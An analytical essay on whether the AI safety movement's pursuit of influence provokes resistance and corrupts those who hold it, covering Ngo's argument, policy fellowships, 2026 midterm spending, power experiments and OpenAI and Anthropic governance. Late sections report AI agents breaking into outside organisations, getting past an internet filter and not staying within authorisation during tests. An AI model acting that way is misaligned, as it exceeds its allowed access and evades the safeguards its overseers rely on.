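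Ngo's remedies all involve accepting less control. He would put more effort into legitimacy, for instance by informing the public or designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He would also care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, since many of them will come to worry as they see the evidence. In a later addition, which he thought might matter most in practice, he asked people to stop believing that they must ensure a good outcome. Someone who believes this has to control anyone who might upset the plan. Those people resist, which worsens the outlook and leads the planner to seek still more control. Ngo's advice is nearly the opposite of the "heroic responsibility" that Ryan Kidd of MATS learned from Harry Potter fan fiction.

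In the discussion that followed, Ngo rejected the idea that a movement can avoid the problem by gaining power more cleverly. He thought an individual often can, and that nobody minds if a person who wants a job in housing policy goes to a networking event. But he worried about a whole movement taking every such opportunity.

One reader objected that anybody who still dismisses AI risks probably lacks some important kind of competence. Ngo agreed, but said the people who take the risks seriously usually lack other kinds, because people with a talent for abstract ideas are seldom good at acting quickly in complicated situations.

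### Objections

Ngo worked at OpenAI when he published the post, and he added a note about this only after readers complained. One of them wrote that much of the behaviour he described was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from acquiring more power than any company in history. Ngo answered that everyone already expects companies to seek power. His advice would have suited OpenAI, which would have an easier time if its critics held back. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't reveal a flaw in it. Ngo has since resigned from OpenAI, according to the podcast Manifold, and he went on developing the same ideas.

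The comparison with other movements has very little evidence behind it. A commenter asked whether Ngo was sure that the Sierra Club, the Fabian Society or the Mont Pelerin Society sought less power, and whether reorganising all of society around ecology was a more modest aim than making AI companies take safety seriously. Ngo replied that he had only said "most" advocacy groups, and that movements differ in too many ways to compare easily. He added rapid growth to his list of distinguishing features. Nobody in the exchange gave figures, such as money raised or staff placed in government. Ngo's argument doesn't need the comparison, though, because if people resist power, their resistance depends on how much power a movement has, not on how it ranks among other movements.

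Another objection is that regulation always angers whoever pays for it. Environmentalists want polluters to bear the cost of pollution, so polluters fight them no matter how tactful they are. AI developers have the same reason to fight safety rules. Ngo's remedies can't remove this opposition, but they might affect whether people who don't bear the costs join it.

Ngo and his critics disagreed about whether safety advocates had provoked the accelerationists' resistance. Ngo claimed that safety advocates' hostility to open-source AI was perhaps the biggest reason the accelerationists grew from a group of anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised political force. His evidence that this won them allies was only his conversations with several principled libertarians, who had moved towards accelerationism because they opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties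 on developers of large models. A critic answered that people who want the fastest possible progress would have clashed with anyone who proposed to slow it down. Both could be right, since the accelerationists would have been hostile anyway but might have found fewer allies.

Oliver Habryka denied that AI safety has a single power base, though he thought the idea had been more accurate before the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. He said that his own organisation, Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, tries to inform people without putting itself and its friends in charge, and he pointed out that Open Philanthropy was not allowed to fund it. Ngo conceded that Lightcone sought power less than almost any other group in the field, but he compared Habryka to an Episcopalian who insists that he has nothing to do with the Baptists, although they visit each other's churches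 and support many of the same policies. The two were partly answering different questions, because Habryka described how the groups treat each other, while resistance depends on how they look to outsiders.

In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) went further, arguing that AI safety had begun to affect the world at large, where mistakes do more harm. A failing start-up goes bust, but a campaign for bad regulation can succeed and do great damage. His example was environmentalism, which he blamed for blocking nuclear power and so worsening climate change. He admitted being provocative and told his audience to discount his claims by about a fifth.

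Ngo expected nearly everyone to end up worrying about AI, but for different reasons. Some people fear anarchy, in which terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, and they want central control. Others fear that a few officials or companies will control AI, and they want to spread it widely. Each camp is alarmed by the other's solution, so a movement can provoke resistance even from people who agree that AI is dangerous. Ngo linked these camps loosely to the Democrats and the Republicans, and he wanted AI rules to have checks and balances as strong as those in a constitution. He also wanted people working at this scale to rely on good character, because politics has few clear rules. One reader objected that telling people to be virtuous doesn't show them what to do.

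A reviewer who revisited the 2024 post more than a year later scored it zero. The reviewer accepted its facts but thought that Ngo and many of his readers had greatly underestimated how hard it is to keep AI safety out of party politics. The reviewer argued that social sorting has left American voters so divided that any issue will polarise them once it gets enough attention, unless the country adopts something like proportional voting. Advocates need that attention to get laws passed, so in the reviewer's view they have to accept some polarisation however cooperative they are. The reviewer gave no data, but if the argument is right, Ngo's own remedy has a drawback he didn't account for, because informing the public also draws attention to the issue.

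### A contest over influence

A small model shows when resistance merely reduces a gain and when it wipes the gain out. It is an illustration with invented numbers.

A movement spends x on influence and a rival spends y. The movement's share of the influence is x/(x + y), and the rival gets the rest. The rival values the whole prize at 100 and chooses y to maximise

100 × y/(x + y) − y.

The derivative with respect to y is 100x/(x + y)² − 1, which is zero when x + y = 10√x. The rival's best response is therefore y = 10√x − x, which gives the movement a share of √x/10.

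Suppose the movement raises its spending from 4 to 16, and its share rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the rival had kept spending 16, the share would have reached 0.5. Resistance therefore cancelled 0.1 of the possible gain of 0.3, or a third.

The movement also had to spend four times as much to double its share. But in this model, resistance can cancel a gain completely only if the rival comes to care more about the prize. If the rival values the prize at V, the movement's share is √(x/V), which gives the following results.

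| Movement spends | Rival values the prize at | Rival spends | Movement's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 100 | 24 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 400 | 64 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 400 | 36 | 0.1 |

If the movement's expansion alarms the rival so much that V rises from 100 to 400, the whole gain disappears, and if V rises further, the movement ends up worse off than before. This is the outcome Ngo fears. But V may also rise simply because AI is becoming more valuable to everyone. In that case, the movement's share would have fallen to 0.1 if it had kept its spending at 4. A movement that raised its spending from 4 to 16 and still has a share of 0.2 may think it wasted its money, even though it has twice the share it would otherwise have had. The movement's share before and after is the same in both cases, so comparing the two doesn't show why V rose.

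In the model, two sides divide a fixed amount of influence. This assumption fits a contest for a seat in Congress better than it fits efforts to improve public understanding, which can succeed without either side losing influence.

### Policy fellows in Washington

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought Ngo's kind of resistance to a national audience. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022. Three senators who led the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity.

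Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Tim Stretton, of a group that monitors Congress, saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and the fellows might help write rules for both. A former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. These critics objected to the arrangement itself, much as Ngo would predict, and didn't have to show that a fellow had acted in bad faith.

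Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks. However, according to an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that Politico found, the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also valued ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview.

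The fellows were a small part of what Open Philanthropy spent in Washington. It had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of them, while a single think tank at Georgetown University had received $97 million in two grants. Politico nevertheless led with the fellows, probably because they sat in the offices where senators were working on AI bills. The critics also disliked that the connections were hard to see. The network made this problem worse when a researcher at RAND, a think tank that had received Open Philanthropy money, sent a licensing proposal to other policy groups and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not yet final.

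Fortune (2023) picked up Politico's story within days and wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that several well-funded AI think tanks had appeared in recent months, most of them with links to effective altruism. Civil-rights and consumer groups were building their own network to press for action on present harms. They had held a briefing on Capitol Hill in late September, before Politico's story, so the publicity can't have started that effort. Raji thought these groups were far behind in money and organisation.

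None of this stopped the fellowship. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that by late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and two departments. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and favours funding Horizon, found that every fellow had received a placement and that all who finished had stayed in policy or public service. A Rutgers notice invited applications through August 2026 for fellowships starting in 2027.

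The suspicion also lasted. When the Washington Examiner later covered controls on exporting advanced chips to China, it reused Stretton's 2023 remark about a conflict of interest. Some of the damage would go unreported, for example if a senator's office quietly decided against taking a fellow.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the fellows. Zwetsloot and his critics agreed that Congress lacked people with technical knowledge, and other programmes, such as TechCongress, could have supplied some. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. Many people concerned with national security already wanted such controls, so Banks might have introduced the same bill without a fellow. The resistance failed to close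 the programme, but nobody has shown how much influence the programme had for the resistance to cancel.

### The charge that Anthropic wanted to capture its regulator

Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes the rules of its industry in its own favour. Raji made a version of this accusation in 2023, arguing that a licensing system would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because only a few companies could cope with it. Open Philanthropy's spokesman answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies, not smaller ones. Other experts told Politico they doubted this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already said he opposed licensing because it looked like picking winners.

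In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he thought would hurt start-ups. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the law spares smaller companies. Its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

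That threshold is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups. But a company that already writes safety plans will still have an advantage, because it will spend less to comply with such a law than a large rival that doesn't write them.

Ngo warned in 2024 that the quarrel over open-source AI might help produce a White House strongly opposed to AI regulation. Sacks's attack fits that warning, but it fits the other explanations equally well. Sacks opposed state regulation of AI, so he had reason to attack its best-known supporter in the industry, whatever tone Anthropic took. State regulation also did not depend on Anthropic. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, though the governor vetoed it. If Anthropic had kept quiet in 2025, California would probably have kept trying to regulate AI, and Sacks would have had to attack someone else.

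### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 offer a larger test, because both sides spent openly. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and technology investors. It wanted light federal regulation. Public First, which wanted stricter rules, followed some months later to counter it, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated non-profit, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic donated on the condition that the non-profit not spend the money on elections.

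In this contest, the industry's committee moved first and the safety advocates resisted it. The advocates ended up spending more, going by the totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
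| New York's 12th district | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |

The win counts are a poor measure of influence because a committee can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also gave to many candidates in safe seats, and two of its races were still undecided when the count appeared.

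The two networks fought each other in several primaries and spent the most on June's Democratic primary in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39% with most votes counted. But Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that Bores was the underdog from the start. The retiring congressman and the governor had endorsed Lasher, and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor, put at least $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent. Some observers thought the attacks had only made Bores better known. So Lasher would probably still have won without any AI money on either side.

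In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He did not distinguish between the company that wanted more regulation and the one that wanted less. This is perhaps the clearest evidence for Ngo's claim that outsiders react to power and pay little attention to the reasons people give for wanting it.

The win hurt Leading the Future in other ways. NDTV Profit reports that the race mobilised safety advocates, and that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees protested. The donation was about three times what the network had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. In Florida, after the network had spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, he came out in favour of state AI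 rules that its funders opposed.

Both networks then mostly withdrew. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but a few days before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that, in a late exception, committees close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

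The industry's spending may have caused some backlash and helped its opponents win. After the June primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that the industry's groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters. But voters had other reasons to be angry, above all the data centres going up near their homes. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits the data centres with shaping several important races. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them, and in an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. The Democrats also had a very good year overall. Fairshake spent over $40 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio in 2024 and claimed the credit when he lost his Senate seat. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep him out, and he won. The national mood alone could explain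 both results.

The same caution applies to the safety advocates' successes. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado both won House seats with help from Public First. But both had made their names with state AI laws before the network existed, and they ran in a year when voters liked such laws. Public First's money probably mattered more in primaries, where candidates are less well known. It spent over $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, who beat a progressive challenger in North Carolina. NDTV Profit calls her win narrow, while Miller and colleagues write that she sailed to victory.

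If Public First had stayed out, Leading the Future could have threatened supporters of regulation unopposed, and some candidates might have dropped the subject. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, notes that high-profile industry spending led some candidates to stop commenting on AI. He worries that safety money could have similar effects. If it goes through a few visible groups that use the same tactics, opponents have something to rally against, so he would rather spread it across a wide field. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise argues that the field may need a broader base of ordinary supporters to get what it wants, which is close to Ngo's advice about legitimacy.

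Passing a law also takes more influence than blocking one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so 41 senators are enough to block one. A movement that doubled its share from 0.2 to 0.4 would have done well in the contest model, but if those were shares of the Senate, it would still be 20 votes short of passing most bills.

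## Does power change those who acquire it for good ends?

A movement could outlast all its opponents and still fail if the people who held its influence no longer used it to pursue the movement's goals. This could happen in three ways. Power attracts people who want it for its own sake. It may also change people who didn't want it for that reason. And competitors, investors and staff can push an organisation away from its goals even if its leaders' intentions stay the same.

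Even if power changes nobody, its attraction for some people can change who leads a field. Suppose one in ten people in a field wants power for its own sake, and these people are three times as likely as their colleagues to win each promotion. The odds that a given person is one of them start at 1 to 9 and triple with each promotion, so they make up 25% of people promoted once, 50% of those promoted twice and 75% of those promoted three times. These invented numbers illustrate how a field of mostly unambitious people could end up with ambitious leaders.

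The remedy depends on which of the three is at work. Careful hiring might keep out people who crave power, but it won't help if the job changes whoever holds it. Replacing the leaders is pointless if their successors face the same investors.

### Experiments on power

Watching powerful people can't show whether power changed them. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues point out in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015) that people who are already corrupt may be the ones who seek power. Psychologists avoid this problem by randomly assigning people power, or at least a feeling of power.

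In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky and colleagues asked some volunteers to recall having power over another person and others to recall being under somebody's power. Each volunteer then drew a letter E on their forehead. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to them and backwards to anyone facing them.

In another of these experiments, 42 students read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant and then emailed the friend who recommended it, saying it was marvellous. The students, unlike the friend, knew this was sarcasm. Those who had recalled having power expected the friend to find the message less sincere (3.74 on average, against 4.84 for the other group). They seemed to forget that the friend lacked their information. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large, but with so few students the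 true figure could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.41.

The effect was probably much smaller than the original study reported. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, which failed. It had 2,969 participants, about seventy times as many as the original, and the two groups averaged 3.75 and 3.80. The forehead experiment has replicated little better. When Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and online, only the American online group leaned the way the theory predicts. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.33, which includes the ratio of 1 that would mean no effect.

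Other results of this kind have also shrunk. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* describes a repeat of a 2009 experiment, with 295 people instead of 113. The experiment compared power over others with freedom from other people's power. The original found that both kinds made people readier to act but had opposite effects on stereotyping. The repeat found no effect on readiness to act and a much smaller one on stereotyping, where neither kind of power differed significantly from having none. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, and found that making people feel powerful for a short time had no significant average effect on how much they helped others.

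An average near zero could result from opposite effects that cancel out. Sturm and Antonakis, in *Interpersonal Power* (2013), note that power gives people the freedom to express themselves, so its effects may depend on what they were like beforehand. DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, tested this with a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. They measured moral identity, roughly how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. Feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity act less selfishly and notice more quickly that a decision had a moral side. It had the opposite effects on people with a weak moral identity. In 2024, Lamprinakos and four colleagues reported that power could similarly increase or reduce cheating, depending on which thoughts the feeling of power reinforced.

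This is only weak reassurance for people who seek power for good ends. They presumably have strong moral identities, but nearly everyone who wants power can describe themselves that way, and people made to feel powerful in an experiment have little at stake.

### Giving people real power over money

Bendahan and colleagues thought that imagining or remembering power was a poor substitute for having it, so they gave students at a Swiss business school real power over other students' pay. They defined power as the number of people a leader can affect and the number of options the leader has. In their first experiment, they randomly chose 162 of the 478 participants to be leaders. Each leader had either one or three followers and either three or four options, and made a single anonymous decision while the followers sat in the same room.

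Leaders could keep the default payments, give up a little of their own to make payments more equal, or take more for themselves at the followers' expense. The selfish options always took 6 points from the followers for every 5 the leader gained, so the group lost overall. Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39% predicted chance of choosing selfishly. This rose to 61% with more followers, 59% with an additional option, and 78% with both.

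The second experiment, with 168 leaders, ran for fifteen rounds in three stages. Beforehand, all participants said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the selfish option, and everyone then heard this result. Each leader began with one follower. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders each received two more followers, and in the third they received a fourth option. The payments, in points, were as follows.

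| Option | Leader | Sole follower | Each of three followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Equal | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Selfish | 150 | 10 | 50 |
| Very selfish (third stage only) | 250 | not available | 10 |

Among leaders who had not called the selfish option responsible, 53% of those with little power still broke their own rule by choosing it at least once in the last two stages. Gaining power raised that share to 81%.

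Leaders who scored high on a personality measure of honesty behaved better at the start, but power made their behaviour worse by about as much as it did other leaders'. This seems to conflict with the finding on moral identity, though the two studies measured different traits and may both be right. Together they give little support for the idea that good character is enough to prevent this. The effect of power was more than twice as strong in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone, although it was clear in both groups.

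Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. A leader gains l for each unit taken, and feels discomfort θ(p) for each unit beyond what the social norm allows, where p is the leader's power. The leader breaks the norm if l is greater than θ(p). They assume that θ falls as p rises, so more powerful leaders feel less bad about taking too much.

The experiments do not establish that θ falls, however, because extra power also changed the leaders' options, and the same people may have faced a bigger temptation. With three followers, the selfish option took 20 points from each of them instead of 60 from one person, which a leader with an unchanged conscience might find easier. The fourth, very selfish option tripled the possible gain from 50 points to 150, and adding it had the larger effect. The predicted chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a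 stage rose from 20% to 25% with three followers, and from 25% to 39% when the fourth option was added.

Whether power changes leaders or only adds temptation affects how long the damage lasts. If it only adds temptation, limits on what a leader can take should restore good behaviour at once. Otherwise, the distinction may not matter much to anyone designing an organisation, since the money is lost either way.

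Power in an organisation could be more or less harmful than power in the laboratory. Followers in these experiments could not complain, resign or vote, whereas a chief executive has to worry about a board, staff and journalists. But a chief executive also has years to get used to power, and can often influence who sits on the board. The biggest difference is in what the power was for. The Swiss students took money they knew they were not supposed to take. A founder who believes that humanity's survival depends on her company can break a promise and think she is doing her duty, a justification that none of these experiments tested.

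### Michels and mission drift

The sociologist Robert Michels gave the classic account of how an organisation can change its purpose without anyone acting in bad faith. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied socialist parties, above all Germany's Social Democrats, because they seemed the least likely to be run by a few people, and he found that even they were. Thousands of members can't negotiate or edit a newspaper together, so they appoint officials. The officials learn skills that ordinary members lack, and they control the party's money, its press and the agenda of its meetings. Most members are busy or grateful and let the officials run the party.

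Michels thought the officials' aims then shifted. Many were former workers who could not easily go back to a factory, so their livelihoods came to depend on the party. They grew cautious about anything that might endanger it, and treated its survival as if it were the survival of socialism. He called the tendency towards rule by a few an "iron law".

Michels's iron law of oligarchy has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman, 1956) describes an American printers' union in which two parties had competed for decades and regularly voted each other out. Printers earned nearly as much as their union's officers, so an officer who lost an election and returned to printing lost little pay. Printers also had clubs and friendships outside the leaders' control. Most organisations lack these conditions, but they can deliberately create at least some of them.

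Evidence on mission drift in charities and similar bodies is mixed. Microfinance is a good test because its lenders set out to serve poor people and many later turned to commercial funding. A lender that drifts towards richer customers should make larger loans. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) followed lenders in many countries over eleven years and found that the industry's average loan had not grown, though loans tended to grow where average profits rose.

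Hospitals offer a closer parallel to a non-profit that becomes a business. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that had switched to for-profit ownership with similar hospitals that had not. The switch improved their finances, but the researchers found no difference in death rates or in the proportion of poor patients they treated. Becoming a business evidently doesn't always destroy a mission. However, hospitals must meet outside standards and their patients' deaths appear in public records, while no comparable record exists of whether an AI company has made the world safer.

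### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to develop AI for everyone's benefit, free from any need to make a profit. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work), would become a race with no time for safety. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project with similar values that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

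OpenAI's Charter promised to help a rival reach AGI first if that rival was careful enough, had the right values and was close enough to the goal. Few companies have made such a promise. But OpenAI kept for itself the decision on whether a rival met these conditions, and it has never announced that one did. The Charter also made the argument for capacity. OpenAI expected to need substantial resources, and it promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, without concentrating power unduly.

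Less than a year later, in March 2019, OpenAI created a profit-making arm. It said it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff, more than donors would give. The non-profit's board stayed in charge, and the first investors could earn at most a hundred times what they had put in, so an investment of $10 million could return up to $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the non-profit. Supporters could see this as a way to raise money without giving up the mission, while critics could object that so high a cap would rarely apply. The cap would matter little if OpenAI became an ordinary successful company, but a great deal if it built AGI and captured a large part of the world economy.

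The board's authority was tested in November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with them. Holden Karnofsky, who had taken Open Philanthropy's seat in 2017, had left the board by then, but Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, was one of the four. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back, and Toner and two of the other three directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

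OpenAI's board had complete formal power over the company but very little in practice, because staff and investors could undo its decision to remove Altman. This could have happened without anyone becoming corrupt. The result would have been the same whether employees trusted Altman, feared for the company or wanted the money.

OpenAI gave its own explanation in March 2024, when lawyers it had hired concluded that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down. They did not think that worries about product safety had caused his dismissal, and they found that his conduct had not made it necessary. Two months later, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, wrote in *The Economist* that corporate self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make profits. They were not neutral, because they had lost the fight, but their account fits what happened better than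 the lawyers' does. Even if the dispute was purely about trust, directors need to be able to dismiss an executive they don't trust.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit, and to end the non-profit's control of it. Investors wanted ordinary shares, and OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough money without offering them. Former employees protested, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, took an interest. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control.

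OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. According to its announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. OpenAI said this made the Foundation one of the richest charities in history. But the restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits. Under the old structure, if OpenAI built AGI, the non-profit would have received nearly all the profits above the cap. It will now receive roughly a quarter. The Foundation and the company also have almost the same board members, so the Foundation supervises the company only formally.

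### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers on 3 September.

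During training on 20 September, another agent got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests.

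This restraint was costly, and anyone who thinks OpenAI has become an ordinary technology company has to explain it. They could argue that an ordinary company would also hold back a product that might break into its customers' systems. The first pause was also short, and both came after something had gone wrong. The shelved release is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on its own tests. Still, OpenAI alone decided when to stop and will decide when to start again.

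OpenAI has used its political influence in more than one direction. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, but its president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation. Brockman gave the money himself, but his wealth and influence come from OpenAI.

### Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic used a form of the argument from responsibility to explain why it builds powerful models itself. It said that some dangers appear only in the largest models, so researchers need access to these models to study them, and that the models are very expensive. Anthropic also hoped that working at the frontier would help it influence policy and industry norms.

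At first Anthropic accepted some limits on how far it would advance AI capabilities. It said it generally kept its research on making models more capable private because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude only after other companies' public models had nearly caught up. By the end of September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in the firm Artificial Analysis's index of leading models.

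Anthropic can defend this change with its founders' original argument for being at the frontier, since a laboratory that falls behind can't study the most dangerous systems. But the same argument would justify any amount of growth, because it includes no standard for how close to the frontier is close enough.

One of two arrangements meant to bind Anthropic is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023. Its trustees own no shares in the company, so they don't profit from its growth, and they can elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety commitments, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that outsiders could not judge the trust's strength because Anthropic had not published how large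 a majority was needed. OpenAI's experience suggests that even if shareholders could not alter the trust, its trustees may hesitate to dismiss a chief executive if the staff would leave with him.

The other was the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It set out levels of danger, modelled on those used for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and the safeguards required at each. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training if its models became more capable faster than it could protect them. The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make weapons.

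The exception to the pledge grew over time. In 2023 Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level without similar protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

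Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may become more dangerous. It replaced the promise with plans for improving safety and regular published reports on risk. Transformer called its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Critics mainly object that a promise to stop is most useful when rivals are close behind, which is exactly when the new policy suspends it. OpenAI's Charter clause was also written for a race, and so far neither company has let its promise determine what it does in one.

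Anthropic's defence may still be correct. If one company's pause only moved its customers and researchers to a reckless rival, keeping the pledge would have been a mistake. But Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, so it could have foreseen this problem. It also benefited from the pledge, which helped persuade safety researchers, legislators and the public that the company was different. People who joined or supported Anthropic partly for that reason could not take back the work or support they had already given when it dropped the pledge.

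### Anthropic's pauses and Amodei's essay

A few months after dropping the general pledge, Anthropic paused some of its work. It disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said that it had halted cybersecurity tests run with outside parties and had suspended the riskier kinds of training for several weeks. This resembles OpenAI's first pause in length and cause. Both companies stopped after an embarrassing incident without needing a formal pledge, so these pauses are little evidence of whether either would stop for a danger that nobody had yet seen.

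On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to bringing in the evaluators. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

A sympathetic reader can see the essay as Anthropic using its influence for the purpose it was meant to serve. Ten days later, however, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and a sceptic may conclude that it wants only others to slow down. The essay is at least consistent with version 3.0, since both treat slowing down as worthwhile only if others do it too. It also suits a company that is already ahead, because an agreed pace would tend to keep competitors in their current order. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta,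 who also has a company to protect, suggested within days that the industry did not need to slow down.

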